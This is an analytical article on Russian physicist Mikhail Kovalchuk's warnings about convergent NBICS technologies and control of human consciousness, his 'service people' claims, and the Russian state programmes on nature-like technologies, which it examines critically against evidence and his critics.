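# Mikhail Kovalchuk's warnings about AI, cognitive technologies and control over human consciousness

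## Kovalchuk's position in Russian science and the terms he uses

Mikhail Kovalchuk (born in Leningrad in 1946) is a Russian physicist and the president of the Kurchatov Institute, the Moscow research centre that grew out of the Soviet atomic bomb programme. Since at least 2015, when he addressed the Federation Council, the upper house of the Russian parliament, he has warned that biology, computing and brain science could together let some people control others, and even breed what he calls "service people", who would have limited self-awareness and serve an elite. He wants the research to continue, and wants Russia to master these technologies itself so that it does not depend on other countries for them.

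Kovalchuk advises the Russian state on science and runs one of its largest research centres. His terms (NBICS, nature-like technologies) have entered government orders but are unfamiliar outside Russia, and his warnings are hard to follow without them.

### Career and influence

Kovalchuk became known for his work in X-ray physics. In *Его картина мира* (2026), a profile in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Симонов writes that Kovalchuk's research laid the foundation for the X-ray standing wave method, which combines X-ray diffraction with spectroscopy to study the structure of matter. Kovalchuk directed the Institute of Crystallography of the Russian Academy of Sciences from 1998 to 2013. In 1999 he also took charge of the Kurchatov synchrotron centre, whose ring accelerator produces intense X-rays for studying materials.

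Kovalchuk became head of the Kurchatov Institute in 2005. A presidential decree of 7 December 2015 appointed him to his present post, according to Scientific Russia's *NRC Kurchatov Institute*. Sources differ on the years between. Симонов writes that he headed the institute from 2005 to 2015, while Scientific Russia gives 2010 as the end of his first directorship. Vladimir Putin has renewed the appointment for five years from 31 December 2025, according to Particle.news' *Putin Reappoints Kovalchuk to Lead Kurchatov Institute*.

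The institute began in 1943 as Laboratory No. 2, set up to develop a Soviet nuclear weapon. Its staff built the first nuclear reactor in Eurasia and the first tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber for fusion experiments. It answers directly to the government and is not part of the Academy of Sciences, where Kovalchuk suffered his best-known defeat. In 2007 the Academy's presidium made him acting vice-president for nanotechnology. He could not hold the post permanently because the Academy's charter reserves it for full members, and he was a corresponding member, the lower rank. In May 2008 the Academy refused him full membership, despite pressure from Putin. He was still a corresponding member in 2026.

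Kovalchuk's authority comes more from the state than from election by his peers. He was secretary of the president's science council from 2001 to 2012, then joined the presidium of its successor. His brother Yury is a banker close to Putin. Vechnaya Molodost's *Official people of Mikhail Kovalchuk* (2016), a translated and openly critical Radio Liberty article, credits him with "serious political weight" and influence over how Russia divides its science budget. He has presented popular science programmes on television. In August 2026 Putin gave him the title Hero of Labour.

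A government order on nature-like technologies provides better evidence of his influence. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the order, Правительство Российской Федерации's *Распоряжение от 21 февраля 2026 г. № 337-р* (2026), in February 2026. It puts the Kurchatov Institute in charge of the research plan's scientific direction and of monitoring and assessing the results, although the institute will carry out part of the work itself. Several passages repeat, almost word for word, an article that Kovalchuk had published seven years earlier with two colleagues at the institute, Oleg Naraikin and Ekaterina Yatsishina. That article, by Ковальчук, Нарайкин and Яцишина (2019), *Природоподобные технологии* ("Nature-like technologies"), contains his fullest definitions.

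### From NBIC to NBICS

The older of his two main terms, NBIC, is American. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, officials at the US National Science Foundation, introduced it in 2002 as a label for four fields they expected to merge. Nanotechnology builds materials and devices out of atoms and molecules. Biotechnology works with living cells and genes, information technology with data, and cognitive science with the mind and brain. Their report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, promised that the four fields together would make people more capable.

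Kovalchuk and colleagues argue that these different fields should merge because two of them apply to both living and non-living things. Information technology stores and transmits information whatever its origin, and nanotechnology assembles atoms that are the same in a protein as in a chip. They add that linguists, psychologists and sociologists once did most brain research with the methods of the humanities, but researchers now use brain scanners and describe their results in the language of physics and mathematics.

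Alexei Grinbaum, a philosopher of science at France's atomic energy commission who took part in the European debates of the early 2000s, is much more sceptical. Interviewed for the Radio Liberty article, he accepts that disciplines meet when engineers need them for a particular product, such as a robot that interacts with people, but he says the idea that all sciences will merge into one is political rhetoric. In his account, the NBIC label was mainly useful in Washington, where it helped to justify extra money for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal funding programme. That programme covered nanotechnology and biotechnology and had almost nothing to do with information technology or cognitive science. A European expert group wrote its own, milder report, which did not change how Europe funds science.

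Grinbaum also traces the report's ideas directly to transhumanism, a movement that advocates using technology to overcome human biological limits. Bainbridge was a well-known member. Grinbaum said that by 2016 American science policymakers had avoided transhumanism for about ten years, and that Roco himself disavowed it.

This is one participant's recollection, but it bears directly on Kovalchuk's argument. The plan to redesign human beings that alarms him does have an American precursor, written by government officials. But that document was already old when he raised the alarm, and two officials' optimism about human enhancement is weak evidence of a programme to carry it out. Still, the research could continue even if the label went out of fashion. Grinbaum agreed that synthetic biology, and systems that join living and non-living parts, were by then serious research fields in Europe and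 the United States.

Kovalchuk added the S in NBICS, which stands for "socio-humanitarian" technologies, a Russian expression that covers the social sciences and the humanities. A 2016 strategy paper for Russian science credits him with the addition. He founded an NBICS centre at the Kurchatov Institute in 2009.

Kovalchuk and two colleagues introduce the letters of NBICS in an order that helps explain the S. Nanotechnology supplies new materials, and together with biotechnology it yields artificial living matter and hybrids. Information technology lets engineers reproduce the way nature processes information. Cognitive science is then needed to build human-like machines "with elements of consciousness". The social sciences are needed at the next stage, when these machines form a community, interact with one another and with people, and take on social functions. They are also needed to change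 people. To use all this sensibly, the three write, humanity needs a radical transformation of the consciousness of man himself as a social being, and only the full set of NBICS technologies makes it possible.

Kovalchuk warns against control over human consciousness, yet his own programme treats a "radical" change in consciousness as a condition of success. The Russian government kept this requirement in its 2026 order but dropped the word "radical". Neither text explains who would change whose consciousness, or how. The requirement may mean little more than education and a change of values, though the texts tie it to technologies as well as teaching.

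As an example of science and the humanities working together, they describe how Kurchatov researchers used tomography to examine Egyptian mummies from Moscow's Pushkin Museum and learned about the embalming resins, the wrappings and the injuries of the dead. The researchers also used neutrons to look inside old Russian reliquary crosses without opening them.

### Nature-like technologies

Kovalchuk wants to use NBICS to build a "nature-like technosphere", the technosphere being the whole body of human technology. Kovalchuk and colleagues define nature-like technologies as those that reproduce the systems and processes of living nature as technical systems, and that fit into nature's own cycle of resources. A machine that imitates an organ but leaves waste that nothing can absorb would meet only the first part of this definition.

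Kovalchuk's case for nature-like technologies starts from the scarcity of resources. Nature reuses what it produces, so it has gone on for millions of years without running short, but in the past three centuries people have built machines that take resources out of this cycle and do not return them. In a 2016 article, which ПИР-Центр's *Mikhail Kovalchuk and Oleg Naraykin on the potential and threats* (2017) summarises, Kovalchuk and Naraikin describe present technologies as bad copies of separate elements of natural processes. On this view, better generators will not solve the problem, and the remedy has to lie in how machines use energy. According to the 2019 article, the efficiency of energy generation has risen more than three million times in the course of scientific progress, yet consumption has grown faster. The ability to copy living systems would also let people interfere with human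 beings and their evolution, so Kovalchuk treats nature-like technologies as a danger as well as a solution.

Putin took up the idea at the United Nations in September 2015, two days before Kovalchuk's Federation Council speech. He told the General Assembly that emission quotas might ease the climate problem for a while, but that the world needed new technologies "inspired by nature". Pashley noted in *At UN, Putin bids to sponsor climate forum* that the proposal came with little detail. The Kurchatov Institute later proposed an international forum on the subject. *Nature-like and convergent technologies*, published by the UN's industrial development agency (UNIDO), announced the forum as a joint project of the institute, the Russian government and UNIDO.

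The 2026 order sets administrative criteria for the concept. To qualify, a technology should reproduce functions found in nature and fit into the natural resource cycle without disrupting it. It should also save energy and materials, and draw on processes that operate in organisms, cells or molecules. Finally, it should respond effectively to modern challenges and threats, including "hybrid" ones, though this criterion has no obvious link with nature.

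The wording also changed slightly, from technologies that reproduce the processes of "living nature" in 2019 to those that reproduce the processes of "nature" in the order's general definition. The broader wording can include nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun but does not occur in living things, and the order does count fusion as nature-like. Its priorities include a new tokamak and an upgrade of an existing one, along with brain-like computers, brain–computer interfaces, seed breeding and a test centre for marine equipment. The Kurchatov Institute was already doing much of this work.

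Russian lawyers have begun trying to define nature-like technologies more precisely. *On the issue of the legal concept and criteria of nature-like technologies*, a legal article, proposes requiring every new technology, nature-like or not, to fit into the natural resource cycle. That may be good environmental policy, but fitting into the cycle is half of Kovalchuk's definition, and that half would no longer distinguish nature-like technologies from other new ones.

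### The brain, the computer and the light bulb

His favourite illustration is the human brain. Ковальчук and colleagues say it uses no more than 30 watts, while a modern supercomputer uses tens of megawatts. Many writers give 20 watts for the brain. For instance, Antipov's *20 ватт против миллионов* (2026) uses the comparison "20 watts against millions" to introduce work on AI that switches on only where it is needed.

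Take 20 watts for the brain and 20 megawatts for the machine. The ratio is then

20,000,000 W ÷ 20 W = 1,000,000.

A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours between birth and the age of twenty. The machine uses that much in ten and a half minutes.

The gap is real, but the comparison covers only the power each draws, not the work each does. A large computer can serve many people at once. If a million people used the 20-megawatt machine at the same time, each person's share would be 20 watts, the same as a brain. A fair test would measure the energy each needs for the same task, and the result would depend heavily on the task, since no brain can do a supercomputer's arithmetic. The comparison supports the modest claim that brains think on very little power and that engineers have reason to study how. It doesn't support the 2019 article's stronger claim that all the world's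 computers together are less efficient than one average brain, and the article gives no measure of efficiency to back that claim.

Some of their other energy figures look worse. They write, without citing a source, that processing one simple voice request from a smartphone takes about 0.1 kilowatt-hours, enough to boil a litre of water. At that rate, a billion requests a day would need more than four gigawatts of continuous power, the output of about four large nuclear reactors. They also attribute to the International Energy Agency a forecast that networks, data centres and users' devices would take over 30 per cent of the world's electricity by 2025. The 2026 order states that the share "already" exceeds 30 per cent but gives no measurement to support this, so the figure is unreliable.

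Kovalchuk returned to the theme in August 2026, in his first interview as Hero of Labour. He told the state news agency that AI shows how wrongly people have built computers. He then recalled the days when passengers sweated in lifts because of the heat from incandescent lamps, as РИА Новости's *Михаил Ковальчук* (2026) records. Such lamps turn most of their electricity into heat and only a little into light. In the terms of his 2019 article, today's computers have the same fault, because they use an unreasonable amount of energy to do their job.

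In РИА Новости's *Глава Курчатовского института объяснил связь между биоорганикой и ИИ* (2026), Kovalchuk says that when engineers began to build solid-state electronics some sixty years ago, they believed they were copying the brain. But they did not know how the brain processes information, he says, so they used silicon and germanium and built something else. This is why he is interested in neuromorphic computers, whose hardware imitates neurons and the synapses that connect them.

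Kovalchuk has a low opinion of the AI that runs on today's hardware. He said in a documentary that it can do only what people have taught it and "cannot invent anything new", according to Верпета's *Президент "Курчатовского института" объяснил снижение уровня ИИ* (2026). He added that its level was falling because mediocre programmers had replaced the clever people who started the field. This description was badly out of date for the strongest models of 2026, but it helps explain where he sees danger. The 2019 article predicts that nature-like engineering will eventually produce machines with elements of consciousness. On this view, AI that can only repeat what it was taught is no threat by itself until then, and the danger comes from the people who own it.

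## His warning that technology could be used to control people

Kovalchuk gave the best-known version of his warning in a speech to the Federation Council on 30 September 2015. He told the senators that science had made it possible to intervene in human evolution, and that the goal was to create a new subspecies of humans to serve others. He was still making the claim in October 2026. Most of the technologies he points to exist in some form. His evidence that anyone plans to use them this way is much weaker, and the motive he gives has changed over the years.

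### The 2015 speech

The Radio Liberty article that Vechnaya Molodost republished quotes the speech only in fragments, but they add up to a clear argument.

"Today there is a real technological opportunity" to intervene in human evolution, Kovalchuk said, and the aim is to create the service person. Service people would be kept roughly as a farmer keeps livestock: they would have limited self-awareness, others would control their reproduction, and genetically modified organisms would provide them with cheap food.

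Scientists can already alter human heredity. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. But he targeted a single gene linked to HIV infection. Nobody knows which genes to change to reduce a person's self-awareness while keeping them capable of work.

Kovalchuk described two ways technology could be used to control people. The first is to use nanotechnology and biotechnology to produce "artificial living systems with specified properties", including systems that do not exist in nature. The second is to use information and cognitive technologies on people who are already alive. He told the senators that brain research offers a way to easily influence a person's "psychophysiological sphere" (the mind and the bodily processes connected to it).

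Other methods on his list don't require a laboratory. He said that making individual freedom absolute leads to the destruction of sovereign states. He also spoke of planting ideas in the mass consciousness that "contradict natural ones", giving childless families and LGBT values as examples. This is hard to fit with the rest of his warning, because service people have lost control of their own reproduction, while a couple who decide against having children are exercising it. Kovalchuk would presumably answer that the decision is not really theirs, because somebody put the idea in their heads. But he gives no way to tell a planted idea from one that people came to themselves, so any change in values that he dislikes can count as manipulation.

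Kovalchuk quoted a 1974 American memorandum on population and mentioned the work of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but he did not tell the senators directly who was creating service people or for whom. He added that nobody could prevent the creation of service people any more, and that Russia had to understand what place it could take in this civilisation. He proposed putting convergent research first. Grinbaum, who had not heard the speech, told Radio Liberty that such research did not threaten Russia's security and attributed the idea to political rhetoric.

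In *Mikhail Kovalchuk*, a 2016 interview for the state news agency TASS, Vandenko reminded Kovalchuk of the "human servant" and of his remark that artificial cells could become a weapon against a particular ethnic group. Kovalchuk answered at length about science policy. He said that rich countries lure away the best minds, watch open publications for promising work, and set the research agenda even for foreigners who stay at home. Russia, he said, could resist "or be prepared to get enslaved".

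This could mean that he had always intended "service people" as a metaphor for scientists who unknowingly work for another state, which would be a far more defensible claim. But he did not withdraw the biological claim, and he has since repeated it. He also uses the language of mind control loosely. In the same interview, he called a gloomy magazine article about the Russian navy "deliberate brainwashing" aimed at the young.

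### The version in his scientific articles

In their 2019 article, Kovalchuk and colleagues refer readers to the speech for a detailed analysis of the threats. The article is more sober than the speech, and its section on threats does not mention service people, childlessness or LGBT values. They still regard deliberate interference in human evolution as the greatest danger, and divide it into biological and cognitive kinds.

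The biological kind starts with an artificial cell that has only the genes it needs to live and reproduce. Engineers then add functions that make it either a highly effective drug or a component of a weapon of mass destruction that acts selectively on "ethnogenetic groups". The ethnic weapon is doubtful because it would need a genetic marker that nearly everyone in the target group carries and nearly no one outside it does, and human populations overlap too much for such markers to be common. The other example is a species of poppy that is useless for extracting morphine but could be altered to produce it, which would give drug makers a new source.

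The three describe interfaces that connect a brain to a machine, or one brain to another, and that could give a person a prescribed picture of reality. They say that developers are already building systems to regulate the human body so that it can survive extreme conditions, and that human–machine systems under outside control will come next. They also write that the internet already makes it possible to steer individual and mass consciousness "fairly effectively". Brain implants already let paralysed people move a cursor, but nobody has demonstrated one that gives a person a false picture of the world. The article gives no measure of how effectively the internet steers people.

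Kovalchuk and colleagues then explain why these risks are harder to contain than older ones:

- The technologies have both civilian and military uses, with a blurred line between them, so existing means of control do not work.
- They are fairly cheap. Someone could make a weapon in a makeshift workshop and would not need missiles or other costly delivery systems.
- Nobody can foresee everything that will happen once artificial living systems escape into the environment. In India, the United States and Canada, they write, genetically modified crops passed herbicide resistance to wild plants and turned them into "superweeds".

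According to ПИР-Центр, a Moscow arms control institute, Kovalchuk and Naraikin had concluded from this two years earlier that convergent technologies need control from the development stage. They contrasted this with the treaties on nuclear, chemical and bacteriological weapons, which control the results of technology. Inspectors can count finished warheads, but an artificial cell designed as a drug may share almost all of its development with one designed as a weapon, and by the time they differ it may be too late to intervene.

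This is Kovalchuk's most persuasive argument because it does not require a secret plan. A cheap technology with military uses is dangerous even if every government means well. But the argument is in tension with his warning in the speech about a small group that keeps the technology to itself and uses it on everyone else. If people can make these weapons in a makeshift workshop, the main danger is how many people can get them. Both could happen, but strict control over who may do the research would reduce the danger from widespread access and could increase the danger from a small group.

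### The warning in 2026

Kovalchuk discussed service people again in an interview with the magazine Politika in October 2026. РИА Новости's *Глава Курчатовского института назвал две главные угрозы человечества* (2026) quotes the main passages. He said that two new global threats, "cyber and bio", have appeared alongside nuclear deterrence, and that the social order has changed radically at the same time.

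He then claimed that the West has deliberately set out to reduce its own population. He argued that technology is eliminating many occupations and that artificial intelligence will not create enough new jobs to replace them, so the world needs fewer people for its further development. According to him, the West is pursuing this reduction first of all by promoting LGBT life, so that people have no descendants. He also said that Western elites have always wanted service people with limited consciousness, controlled reproduction and a fixed set of functions.

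In the 2015 speech he only hinted at who was responsible, but here he names Western elites. He also told the magazine that those who had long thought about creating such people had "succeeded". He seems to mean an older kind of servant, produced by social means rather than genetics, since he goes on to say that genetics could produce a "new type". If he did mean genetically altered people, the claim is unlikely, because a child conceived on the day of the 2015 speech would have been ten years old when he gave the interview.

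Most of his biological warning in the interview concerned American laboratories. Life.ru's *Ковальчук заявил о десятках биолабораторий США в бывших республиках СССР* (2026) reports his claim that dozens of them appeared in former Soviet republics with the Pentagon's involvement. Говорит Москва's *Михаил Ковальчук заявил о развёртывании секретных биолабораторий США у российских границ* (2026) also reports his claim that Americans took dangerous pathogens from Soviet collections back to the United States. He also said that researchers are modifying viruses under cover of civilian work and that migratory birds could carry these viruses into Russia.

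The United States did fund laboratories in the region, officially to secure pathogens and detect outbreaks. Kovalchuk infers that they were meant for attack. The laboratories' existence alone cannot show whether he is right because, in line with his own point about dual use, civilian and military laboratories may own the same equipment.

Two weeks earlier he had made a vaguer remark about the Russian mind, reported in Мулько's *Ковальчук заявил о сильном влиянии американской морали на психику россиян* (2026), a short piece for the state broadcaster. He said that "imposed" consumerism and American morality had strongly affected people's psychology, and that he wanted to counter this by showing Russians, especially the young, pictures of unspecified "horrors". He is proposing to influence young people's minds through images and emotion, which is close to what he accuses the Americans of doing,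 though many countries teach their history this way and it isn't necessarily sinister. His objection here is to the content and source of the influence.

### Where AI comes in

Kovalchuk's warnings often appear in the news alongside warnings about AI, but he rarely mentions AI in them.

| Statement | Technologies he names | Does he name AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Federation Council speech, 2015 | Nano-, bio-, information and cognitive technologies | Not in the passages that Radio Liberty quotes |
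| TASS interview, 2016 | Convergent technologies | Yes, as something his institute wants to develop |
| Article with Naraikin and Yatsishina, 2019 | Artificial cells, brain interfaces, the internet | Not in the section on threats |
| Remark on American morality, September 2026 | None | No |
| *Politika* interview, October 2026 | Genetics, "cyber", AI | Yes, but only in connection with jobs |

Even in October 2026, Kovalchuk did not say that AI could control anyone's consciousness. In the published quotations, he blames the loss of occupations on "the development of technologies" in general and mentions AI only to say that it will not create enough new occupations. His terms "information technologies" and "cyber" are broad enough to include AI, so his warning can extend to it. But the warning is mainly about biology and brain science, and AI is a late addition, which fits his low opinion of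 what AI can do.

### The 1974 memorandum and DARPA

The memorandum that Kovalchuk quoted to the senators appears to be National Security Study Memorandum 200, a study of population growth associated with Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. In Radio Liberty's version of the quotation, population policy is becoming very important for American economic interests, and the United States needs to create social and psychological conditions in which births will fall in an "allegedly spontaneous" way.

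The first point is plausible, since historians usually describe the study as an examination of how rapid population growth in poorer countries might affect American security and supplies of raw materials. The second looks suspicious. Officials who want to lower birth rates have no reason to call the decline "allegedly" spontaneous in their own document, though someone exposing a plot would. The English wording is also a translation of Kovalchuk's Russian, which could have introduced errors. Until someone finds the sentence in the original text, it is safer to treat it as a paraphrase by Kovalchuk or his source.

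Even if quoted accurately, a study of births in poorer countries is not evidence for Kovalchuk's 2026 claim that Western governments want fewer births at home. The motives also differ. In 1974, long before generative AI, the concern was American economic interests abroad, whereas Kovalchuk now says the West is responding to a shortage of jobs.

His reference to DARPA is harder to check because he left out the details. He told the senators that he knew examples of the agency's work on mind control and "ethnogenetic systems", and that the project names were enough to show the scale, but the passages Radio Liberty quotes include none of these names. DARPA has openly funded synthetic biology and brain implants, and it generally presents the implants as treatment for injured soldiers. He may have had such projects in mind, and it is reasonable to worry about other uses a military agency might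 find for them. But a project's name reveals little about what it can do, and nothing in the quoted speech connects any of this work to a plan to breed servants.

### Jobs and birth rates

Kovalchuk's claim about jobs is the part of his argument closest to ordinary economic debate. The economist Igor Lipsitz predicts in a new book that AI will bring a global catastrophe in the labour market. Kapanadze (2026), in *Robotize this*, disagrees. He writes that new technologies make some occupations redundant because people and machines get more done in less time, and that a society can use that gain to consume more or work less. The business daily Коммерсантъ, in *Нужны ли люди экономике будущего* (2026), also expects AI to change the structure of employment and make human labour more valuable. Kovalchuk's forecast is therefore a serious position on an open question, and it may turn out to be right.

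His next step is much weaker, because companies needing fewer workers does not mean that anyone wants fewer people. Governments would still want taxpayers and soldiers, and companies would still want customers. Lower birth rates would also be a slow remedy, since a child born in 2026 will not look for work until the 2040s. And it is unclear why an elite would breed human servants if machines can do most jobs. Kovalchuk could reply that machines will remain too limited for some kinds of service, but the more limited they are, the fewer jobs they will take.

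The population claim also fits poorly with known birth trends. Fertility in much of Western Europe fell below the replacement level, about 2.1 children per woman, in the 1970s, well before any government there legally recognised same-sex couples. South Korea does not recognise same-sex marriage and has had one of the lowest birth rates in the world. Russia has banned what it calls the LGBT movement as extremist, and its birth rate is also well below replacement. Many Western governments, like Russia's, pay child benefits and fund parental leave, which states trying to shrink their populations would be unlikely to do.

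Still, people who value careers or personal freedom more may well have fewer children, and governments influence values through schools and the law. But Kovalchuk needs to show that Western governments lowered the birth rate on purpose. A falling birth rate is not enough to show this, and he cites no policy document in which a Western government states such an aim for its own citizens.

### Similar warnings from Fadeev and Malofeev

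Other Russian public figures gave related warnings in 2026 that focused more on AI. In July, Valery Fadeev, who heads the president's human rights council, presented a report at the Federation Council on the danger of "dehumanisation". According to Новоселова's *Главная угроза эпохи - расчеловечивание* (2026), the report dismisses a machine revolt as fantasy and warns instead of people quietly becoming objects of "profiling, correction and control". Fadeev's examples are easier to check than Kovalchuk's, and some are Russian. He complained that anyone can buy more information about a citizen than the KGB ever dreamed of, and that a digital profile can decide who gets a job or a loan. The report proposes five "red lines": machines should not take fundamental decisions about human life and nature, make laws or pass sentences without human authorship, take over the core of culture, raise children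 autonomously, or control nuclear weapons. In August, Konstantin Malofeev, founder of the conservative media company Tsargrad, warned of "technofascism" and a "digital concentration camp". In Полтавец's *Малофеев предупредил о риске технофашизма и цифрового концлагеря* (2026), he describes how this might happen in stages: AI first supplies information, then its recommendations become binding, and finally people lose the right to appeal against them. He expects people who are tired and like their comfort to hand over this power willingly to systems that carry their developers' interests and prejudices. Like Kovalchuk, he concludes that Russia must not fall behind in the technology race.

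## His call for Russia to develop and control these technologies itself

Kovalchuk believes nobody can stop the research he warns about, and he does not want anyone to. In his 2015 speech, he recalled the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union and warned against one country alone owning a technology. He therefore asked the senators to prioritize convergent research and training scientists across disciplines. Much of this has since become government policy, although the comparison with the atomic bomb is the weakest part of the case for it.

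### The comparison with the atomic bomb

The argument is strongest without the idea of service people. It then assumes only that several countries are learning to redesign cells and influence how people think, and that the same laboratories can work for hospitals and armies. If Russia gives up the research, the others will carry on, and Russia will lose the experts who could recognise an attack, develop a vaccine or check what a foreign device does. Buying the technology abroad is no substitute, because the seller can keep the best version, hide a fault in what it sells or cut off supplies. A country without its own technology also has little to bargain with. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, once the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up.

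The Russian government adopted the same reasoning in its February 2026 order on nature-like technologies. After listing their dangers, it concluded that national security now depends on the state's ability to promote them.

The claim that nobody can stop the research is too strong. Many countries ban human cloning, and nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. A Chinese court imprisoned He Jiankui, who edited the genes of embryos. Governments can slow the use of knowledge even if they can't erase it. Kovalchuk could fairly reply that no army needed clones, and that states find it much harder to give up a military advantage.

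Deterrence is a bigger problem for him. It works when a would-be attacker knows that the victim can retaliate and will know who attacked. Nuclear weapons meet both conditions fairly well. In 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days, though Moscow had announced nothing. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and radar can show where a missile came from.

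Tools for influencing minds meet neither condition. A government that demonstrates its method teaches the other side to resist it, so it has good reason to keep the method secret, but a weapon can't deter a country that doesn't know about it. The targeted country might notice only that opinions have changed or that couples want fewer children, which also happens without an attack. Retaliation would do little good either, because if Russia could manipulate Americans as effectively as America manipulated Russians, both populations would have lost control of their own minds.

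Engineered organisms are a little easier to trace. But if people can make such weapons in a makeshift workshop, as Kovalchuk warns, there may be no factory or launch to detect, and the attacker may be a small group with no territory to threaten. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer parallel than the bomb. Moscow signed the 1972 convention banning these weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. It could not openly use a programme it denied having to deter anyone. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

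Part of the case for Russian research survives these objections. Vaccines and detectors protect people whoever the attacker is, and the order's research list includes sensors that can find single virus particles in blood. If intelligence services identify a foreign manipulation campaign, the government can respond with sanctions or expulsions. These are reasons to develop expertise and defences, which Russia can do without having tools of mind control itself.

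Tools of influence also differ from the bomb because a government can use them against its own citizens. They would work best at home, where the state already runs the schools and the main television channels. National ownership, while it protects Russians from a foreign owner, does not protect them from their own government. The order's expected results include a set of brain models for analysing the "psychophysiological state" of workers at critical infrastructure sites. There are good reasons to check whether a reactor operator is exhausted, but Kovalchuk told the senators that this same "psychophysiological sphere" was easy to influence, and the order does not specify what workers may refuse.

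### The 2016 strategy and its critics

Kovalchuk's proposal to the senators soon reappeared in an official draft. On 14 January 2016 Vladimir Fortov, then president of the Academy of Sciences, sent the heads of its departments a document titled "The Concept of the Convergent Technologies Development Strategy". According to Vechnaya Molodost's Radio Liberty article, the cover letter attributed the document to a working group of the education and science ministry, but the document named Kovalchuk as the author of its key elements.

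The concept was much calmer in tone than the speech. It discussed alternative energy, healthcare reform and the exhaustion of Russia's "resource portfolio", and proposed convergence as the remedy. It claimed that Russia already had world-class groundwork in each of the NBICS fields. Radio Liberty found no concrete example in it of what convergence should produce.

The proposal called for NBICS to be a key priority in every strategic document on Russian science. It was vague about funding, but Radio Liberty worked out that the programme would take 5 to 10 per cent of state spending on civilian science, or tens of billions of roubles. The money would come from existing budgets.

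Mikhail Feigelman, a physicist and deputy director of the Institute of Theoretical Physics, called the concept "an attempt to trade air". He accepted that discoveries sometimes happen where sciences meet, but said that nothing viable comes from trying to mate a hedgehog with a frog. He expected the money to come from people who were still managing to do research during an economic crisis. Feigelman's own institute stood to lose from such a change, but his objection still holds, because it is hard to compare a programme with the work it would replace if nobody can say what results to expect from it.

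Grinbaum, the philosopher who described NBIC as a funding slogan, said the political part of the text repeated its American model, Roco and Bainbridge's report, almost word for word, including the claim that a scientific revolution was under way. The word "revolution" first appeared in quotation marks, but these were gone by page 6. He said that Roco himself had since written a report on moving beyond the old idea of convergence, and that Europe organised its research funding around social challenges and key technologies. In his view, hardly anyone in a French ministry would have read past the first page. He was kinder about the last page and a half or two, on current fields such as synthetic biology.

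Grinbaum's criticism weakens the concept's claim that many states had built policy on convergence. It affects Kovalchuk's security argument less, because rival countries could develop the same technologies under any name.

Scientists expected the president's science council to discuss the concept on 21 January 2016, but it was not on the agenda. By one account, several branches of the Academy had sent in negative reviews in time. Kovalchuk still had the support of Mikhail Piotrovsky, director of the Hermitage museum, who told the council that Oriental studies fitted the convergence of sciences Kovalchuk often talked about, and that such "synthetic science" mattered in an age of conflict.

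Kovalchuk does not seem to have answered Feigelman or Grinbaum by name. The closest thing to a reply is the government's claim in the 2026 order that convergence gives results no single science could reach alone. The government gives no example of such a result there either, and it concedes that Russian research on nature-like technologies is still "fragmentary", even though it counts more than 350 scientific and educational organisations able to take part. Kovalchuk's supporters can take this as a reason for stronger central direction, while Feigelman could say that ten years of official encouragement had not made the sciences merge.

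### From a UN speech to a state programme

The idea was more successful under the name "nature-like technologies". In *Speech at the 70th session of the UN Assembly*, Putin (2015) presented them as a way to restore the balance between the biosphere and technology. He wanted countries with strong research to join forces, and offered to co-sponsor a UN forum on resources, habitats and climate. He did not mention brain research or any danger from the technologies themselves. Two days later, Kovalchuk described much the same group of technologies to the senators as a matter of national rivalry.

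Putin signed a decree on developing nature-like technologies in November 2023. In June 2024 he approved a list of 28 priority technologies, *Перечень важнейших наукоемких технологий* (2024), which lists them separately from AI, biotechnology and genetic engineering. The list also includes "socio-psychological technologies" for forming and developing social and interethnic relations, and tools for strengthening "traditional spiritual and moral values". These entries show that the Russian state regards influencing society as a legitimate field of technology, which complicates an argument that treats such influence as a foreign threat. They may, however, cover only harmless work such as surveys and museum projects.

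The 2026 order turned the priority into a plan for 2026–2028. It requires new master's courses, extra programmes for schoolchildren and retraining for teachers, and the science ministry must report on progress every March. Existing state programmes fund the plan, and the money for most of the research comes from the programme that already funds the Kurchatov Institute. A research plan that would need additional funding is not due until 2027. The order does not set aside the 5 to 10 per cent of civilian science spending that Radio Liberty had inferred from the 2016 concept.

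In October 2026 the government also approved a strategy for expanding the "bioeconomy", the production of goods from biological resources and living microorganisms (Российская газета, *В России утвердили стратегию развития биоэкономики до 2036 года. Подробности*, 2026). The February order had called the bioeconomy an important condition for the nature-like technosphere. In November the Kurchatov Institute held the fourth international forum on nature-like technologies in Moscow. Its subjects included medicine, humanoid robots for space and materials for microelectronics, according to Гриценко's *Естественный подбор* (2026).

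Russia is still some way from making everything itself. Kovalchuk told РИА Новости in August 2026 that for its large research machines, such as reactors and synchrotrons, "we do everything important ourselves", except for certain parts. These machines help scientists study materials, but building them doesn't create a chip industry. The order also refers to "critical dependence" on imports in seed production and animal breeding.

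### The brain-like computer

Kovalchuk's neuromorphic computer project comes closest to building what he describes. He explained the project to the newspaper Izvestia in September 2026, and Псковская Лента Новостей's *В Курчатовском институте создают человекоподобный компьютер* (2026) reprints the main passages.

The first task is to join a computer's working memory to its long-term memory. An ordinary computer keeps moving data between storage, working memory and processor, and this can take more energy than the calculation itself. Kovalchuk said his institute and a consortium of technology companies had "already done" this task and cut electricity use by orders of magnitude.

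The second task is a processor built from memristors. A memristor is a component whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it, and which keeps that resistance when the power is off. It resembles a synapse, which grows stronger or weaker with use. Engineers can arrange memristors in a grid, with one at each crossing of a row and a column. If *V* is the voltage on a row and *G* is the conductance of a memristor (how easily it lets current through), the current leaving a column is

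*I* = *V*₁*G*₁ + *V*₂*G*₂ + …

With 0.2 and 0.1 volts on two rows, and conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens, the column's current is 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1 microamperes. The grid has multiplied and added numbers where it stores them. Most of the computation in neural networks consists of sums of this kind, so doing them this way could bring real savings.

After that, Kovalchuk said, comes a computer with "as if living" brain cells, which he called a biomachine.

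| Step | Kovalchuk's account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joined memory | Done, with far lower electricity use | His statement, without a named device, task or measurement |
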